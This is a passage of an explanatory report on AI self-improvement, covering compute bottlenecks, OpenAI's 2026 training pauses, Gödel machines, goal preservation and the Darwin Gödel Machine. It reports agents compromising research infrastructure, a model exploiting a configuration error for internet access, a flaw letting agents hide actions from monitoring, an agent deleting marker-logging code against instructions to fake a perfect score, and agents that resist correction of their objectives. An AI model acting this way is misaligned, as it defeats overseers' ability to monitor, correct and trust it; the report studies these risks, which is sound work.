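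The dispute is about how far better thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, examines this question. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call its findings inconclusive and suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

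Better algorithms may also be useless without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is min(*A*, *T*) · *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. Past algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones. That might be because researchers were looking for methods that suit ever larger models. If so, automated researchers with limited compute could look for other kinds of methods.

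Experiments also take time that better reasoning can't eliminate. Shi and colleagues compare their work with automated research on models of about 124 million weights, where an experiment can take five minutes and an agent could run 288 in a day. With a 30-billion-weight model, results take hours or days, and repeating a run to rule out chance requires another full training run. Experiments on small models are much faster, but methods that work on them may not work on large ones, as happened with the method Anthropic's agents developed for supervising stronger models.

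People can also be a bottleneck. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the job would go only twice as fast. This limit is known in computing as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because its staff now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

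Choosing what to research may be the hardest part to hand over to AI. Sarma and colleagues find that no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda, and people chose the goal in every example in this section. A wrong choice can waste all the work that follows, even if the agents do that work well.

Anthropic responds that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, and that judgement may be one more skill that models acquire. The point about incremental work is strong. But if people always had to do 5% of the work at their present speed, research could become at most 20 times as fast. That would be an enormous change, but further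 gains would require more people or a smaller human share of the work.

Views on the likely outcome differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025 experts gave a median 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. These predictions concern different outcomes, because a system could build a successor that is only slightly better, and self-improvement might still slow to a stop.

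Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. AI systems might improve rapidly at tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising code, and slowly at those that are harder to check. The results on PostTrainBench fit that pattern, though they come from very small models.

### The training pauses of 2026

People can also stop the loop, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. On 20 July, the company shut down the service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

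In August OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra model because the model might be capable of hacking. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total dropped by only about 2%. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall.

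The second pause began in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

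Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in early September, before the second pause, OpenAI's chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. Anthropic says that it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads.

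Stopping a loop in time also depends on seeing what the agents are doing. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws that affected its safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

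## How do these methods differ from unrestricted self-modification?

In every loop described so far, people have prevented the system from changing its objective and, usually, its evaluator. Unrestricted self-modification, an idea much older than language models, would let a system change any part of itself, including those two.

### From Good's argument to the Gödel machine

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

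The argument gives a reason to expect further improvement, but not faster improvement. If each gain is half the size of the last, as in an earlier example, the total levels off. Good also did not specify how the machine would proceed, so it might design a separate successor without changing its own code.

Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, used the term *seed AI* for a program that starts with modest abilities but can understand and rewrite its own design. Such a program would not have to surpass people at first, but much more would depend on its starting design, because later versions could inherit its flaws.

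Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) turned the idea into a precise mathematical design, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The starting program has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any existing method, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other searches for proofs.

The programmers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code, the costs of computing and whatever they know about the environment. They also supply a utility function, *u*, which is the system's objective. It is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

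*u*(switch to the replacement now) > *u*(keep searching)

When the machine finds such a proof, it runs the replacement, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher. The only things it cannot change are those the hardware controls, such as the clock and the incoming data.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of further searching, so a rewrite has to do more than improve on the current program. Suppose the machine would earn 100 points if it never changed, and a certain rewrite would earn it 120 but delete the proof searcher. If further searching would probably turn up something better and bring the expected total to 145, the inequality is false and the machine doesn't switch. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is "globally optimal", by which he means that switching is better than waiting for anything the current searcher would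 find later, not that the new program is the best possible.

This design also avoids a problem in meta-learning, the need for an endless series of outer loops. The utility function accounts for everything that follows a rewrite, including later rewrites, so one proof covers them all. The machine might prove that it should spend 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware. If pressing a lever as fast as possible earned the most reward, it might delete most of its own software.

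### What the proofs depend on

The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. With contradictory axioms, the machine could "prove" that a disastrous rewrite was an improvement. Consistent axioms can also be false. If one axiom is that a sensor never fails, the machine may remove its backup sensor, which makes sense only if the axiom is true.

The machine also has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber's reply that people couldn't do much either if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists is unconvincing, because engineers regularly adopt changes they have tested but could not prove to be improvements.

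Finding a proof can take an enormous amount of computation. The initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each program of length *l* a fraction *K*^−*l* of its time, where *K* is the number of possible instructions. Suppose there are ten possible instructions, and the program that finds the proof is 12 instructions long and runs for 1,000 steps. The search then takes roughly 10¹⁵ steps, or about 12 days on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. If the program is 24 instructions long, the search takes about 32 billion years. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but only after the initial searcher has found a proof.

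Trusting a successor raises a further problem. Suppose a machine acts only after proving from a set of axioms, *T*, that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It cannot foresee each of the successor's actions, so it needs a general principle: if *T* proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows why it can't have one. Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". Then

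if *T* proves (□φ → φ), then *T* proves φ

If *T* could prove the principle for a false statement such as 0 = 1, it could also prove that 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent. A consistent *T* therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this difficulty in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A machine can verify a successor that uses weaker axioms, but each generation could then prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described several ways around the obstacle, all with drawbacks.

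None of this contradicts Schmidhuber's theorem, which guarantees the quality of any rewrite the machine makes but not that it will make one. He expects limited changes, such as doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines, to be much easier to justify. Even then, the machine has to prove that it benefits from doing sooner whatever the faster searcher leads it to do.

### Would a system change its own objective?

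A system that can rewrite its objective could make the objective trivial to satisfy. Schmidhuber's machine may replace its utility function only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it.

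*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that this depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In its example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. The agent discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose the agent values a reward *k* moves ahead at 0.9^*k* of its face value, so that a steady 1 per move is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. It now averages 0.5 per move, and would average 0.1 if it no longer cared about chess. Everitt and colleagues compare three designs:

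| Design | Utility function used to judge the future | Assumed future behaviour | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | either kind | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present one | same as now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | its present one | what the changed agent would do | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, and its only remaining concern may then be to stop anyone from restoring the old function. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make the change by accident. The realistic agent refuses because it still judges the future by chess results, and its future self would play worse chess.

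Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar conclusion about an agent that modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases expected value. The later proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

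Preserving a utility function is harmful if the designers made a mistake in it, because a realistic agent then has reason to resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the function to change as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent may modify itself so that it stops learning. The theorem also covers only the utility function, not its inputs, so a realistic chess agent might leave the function alone and tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins. Finally, the proof assumes that the agent already knows what each modification would do, which a real system would have to learn.

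Ordinary training differs from unrestricted self-modification because the model does not choose its updates. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the rewards and the update rule determined each change to the weights. Everitt and colleagues don't count standard reinforcement learning algorithms such as Q-learning as self-modification, because a single fixed rule determines how experience affects behaviour throughout. Training can therefore change a model's aims even if the model would have chosen to keep them.

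A model still has some indirect influence over its training. The policy gradient reinforces only answers that the model samples, so a model that understood its training could in principle protect its objective, without any write access, by avoiding answers that would lead to the objective being changed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Most current attempts at self-modifying systems use tests instead of proofs. Schmidhuber's earlier practical systems also did this by periodically undoing self-modifications that had not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward.

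Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to coding agents. They point out that even an apparently obvious improvement, such as giving an agent another testing tool, can confuse the model that has to use it, so a proof of its benefit is out of reach. Their system keeps an archive of agents, which at the start contains just one, and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent agent from the archive.
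2. Have a separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task the parent failed and propose one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

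1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + *n*)

where α is the agent's score and *n* is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that scores 50% and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.10. An untried agent that scores 20% gets about 0.047. The weaker agent is therefore chosen about half as often, which gives the search a way out of dead ends.

The agent can change its tools, its prompts and the order in which it works, but not the weights of its language model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all the editing. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python software projects, up from 20.0%. It now edited part of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and made several attempts and picked the best.

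On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is fairer because the search picked its best agent by its score on those 50 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
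|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad edit could impair every later agent, and only about a third of the new agents could still edit code, compared with about half in the full system.

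The third row, in which the original agent made every edit, tests self-improvement most directly. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so letting improved agents do the editing accounted for the other 11 points of the 30-point gain. Some of that difference may come from extra spending, because a full run cost about $22,000, while runs without self-improvement or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its ten-point lead there is probably not due to chance.

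Zhang and colleagues also ran the best agents with other language models. The agent developed on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score there from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent developed on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. The researchers take both results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but the Polyglot agent's gains of just over one point are weak support.

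An agent that cannot edit its evaluator can still cheat it, as one side experiment shows. Claude sometimes wrote out the results of a tool, such as a passing test, without having run it, and the researchers asked the system to fix this. Their checking program inserted markers whenever the agent used a tool, and treated any markers in the model's text as evidence that it had invented a result. One agent soon earned the perfect score of 2.0 by removing the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. This hid the problem from the checker without solving it. Another agent made real progress and scored 1.67. The checking code was hidden from the agents during this experiment, and cheating was more common when they could read it.

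The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related designs. Gödel Agent changes its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools during a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search picks parents by pooling the results of each agent and all its descendants (its family), because, as Iacob and colleagues explain, an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. An agent that solves 3 of 10 tasks but whose family solves 45 of 100 ranks above one that solves 4 of 10 but whose family solves 30 of 100.

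### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that improving an agent's own code is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at the coding benchmark should also get better at editing itself. This isn't true in other subjects, since learning to write better poetry doesn't teach an agent to edit its own code. The system also doesn't modify the step in which o1 proposes an improvement.

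Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put this step within the system's reach. A *hyperagent* is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the whole program, including itself. The archive works as before. The researchers ran each version five times and report the median score on tasks held back from the search:

| Version | Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | Designing rewards for a simulated robot |
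|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, although even guesses would often have been right. The other zeros probably have the same cause, so they are evidence that a fixed meta agent usually failed to correct a simple fault, not that its agents couldn't judge papers. The robot results are more informative, and the editable meta agent also did much better there.

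Hyperagents did not clearly beat the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to each subject, since the differences were not statistically significant. The two systems made similar gains on programming. Hyperagents has the advantage that people did not have to adapt it to each subject.

The strongest evidence that the meta agent itself improved comes from a transfer test. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents developed on paper review and robot rewards, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 attempts to produce a better grader of olympiad mathematics. The original meta agent had a median gain of 0.0, while the transferred ones made large gains. A further comparison showed that nearly all the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the task agent that came with it. The meta agents' additions to themselves included a lasting memory and a way to track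 which changes had worked.

The main experiments still kept the language models, the tests and the method of choosing parents fixed. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating or unlimited improvement. Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine can replace its evaluators, but only with ones that do better on a fixed set of labelled examples.

### What each system may change

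The next table compares these systems with earlier ones. For systems that edit code, "update rule" means the procedure that proposes and makes the edits.

| System | Data | Tasks | Weights | Update rule | Code | Evaluator | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | yes | opponents only | yes | no | no | no | no |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Absolute Zero | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
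| Self-Rewarding Language Models | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | test records only | no | no | partly | yes | no | no |
| Hyperagents | test records only | no | no | mostly | yes | no | no |
| A-Evolve-Training | yes | partly | yes, in another model | partly | training code | no | no |
| Gödel machine | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, with proof | yes, with proof |

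The self-rewarding model used the same weights to write and grade answers, so training could change its grading, but only as a side effect. The model did not select a stricter or more lenient grading standard.

Only the Gödel machine has a "yes" in the last column, and it exists only as a mathematical design. Its row assumes that the machine's software includes each of these parts. A "yes" in that row means that no rule forbids the change, but the machine may be unable to find a proof that permits it.

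### Is the difference only a matter of permissions?

Someone could object that this table describes permissions more than techniques. Engineers could change many entries from "no" to "yes" by giving an agent write access to a few more files. An agent that could edit and run its own training code could use all four methods with nobody setting the limits, by generating data, writing an evaluator, applying reinforcement learning to a copy of itself and comparing update rules by their results.

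Schmidhuber allows his Gödel machine to start from an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and he lists earlier meta-learning methods as possible sources of its first policy. The archive and the selection of parents in the Darwin Gödel Machine are ordinary code, which a coding agent could in principle edit. Its designers also envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, although they have not tried this. In A-Evolve-Training, one of the main limits was that the meta agent could read its instructions but not edit them.

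A system with write access to its own code still needs a way to decide which changes to keep. While the benchmark stays fixed, a higher score is some evidence that an edit helped. If the system can also edit the benchmark, the easiest way to raise its score is to rewrite the tests so that they always pass, and the search that used to find better tools will find that edit instead.

A system that can change its objective needs a standard for choosing a new one. It can use its current objective, as the Gödel machine and the realistic agent do, but it will then keep any mistakes in that objective. It can evaluate each new objective by that objective's own standard, as the hedonistic agent does, but it will then choose an objective that any outcome satisfies. Or it can rely on someone outside the system, but its self-modification is then no longer unrestricted. Reinforcement learning, automated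 evaluation, self-generated data and meta-learning all take a standard of success as given, so none of them can settle which standard the system should use.

Cost would also limit a system that was allowed to change any part of itself. Comparing 80 versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search process, with one full SWE-bench run for each, would cost about $1.8 million at the original prices. Zhang and colleagues kept the process fixed because of the cost, and think improving it could take exponentially more computing.

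A table of what a system may change is only a rough guide to what it can influence. The agent that deleted the markers never had access to the checking code, and didn't need it, because it controlled the checker's input. Agents can also get access that nobody meant to give them, as when OpenAI found in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a possible safeguard, a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest and that the agent cannot modify. This is the opposite of Schmidhuber's design, whose optimality argument relies on all of the software being modifiable. A system that chooses its changes by testing them loses much less by having a protected part, because it has no guarantee of optimality in the first place.
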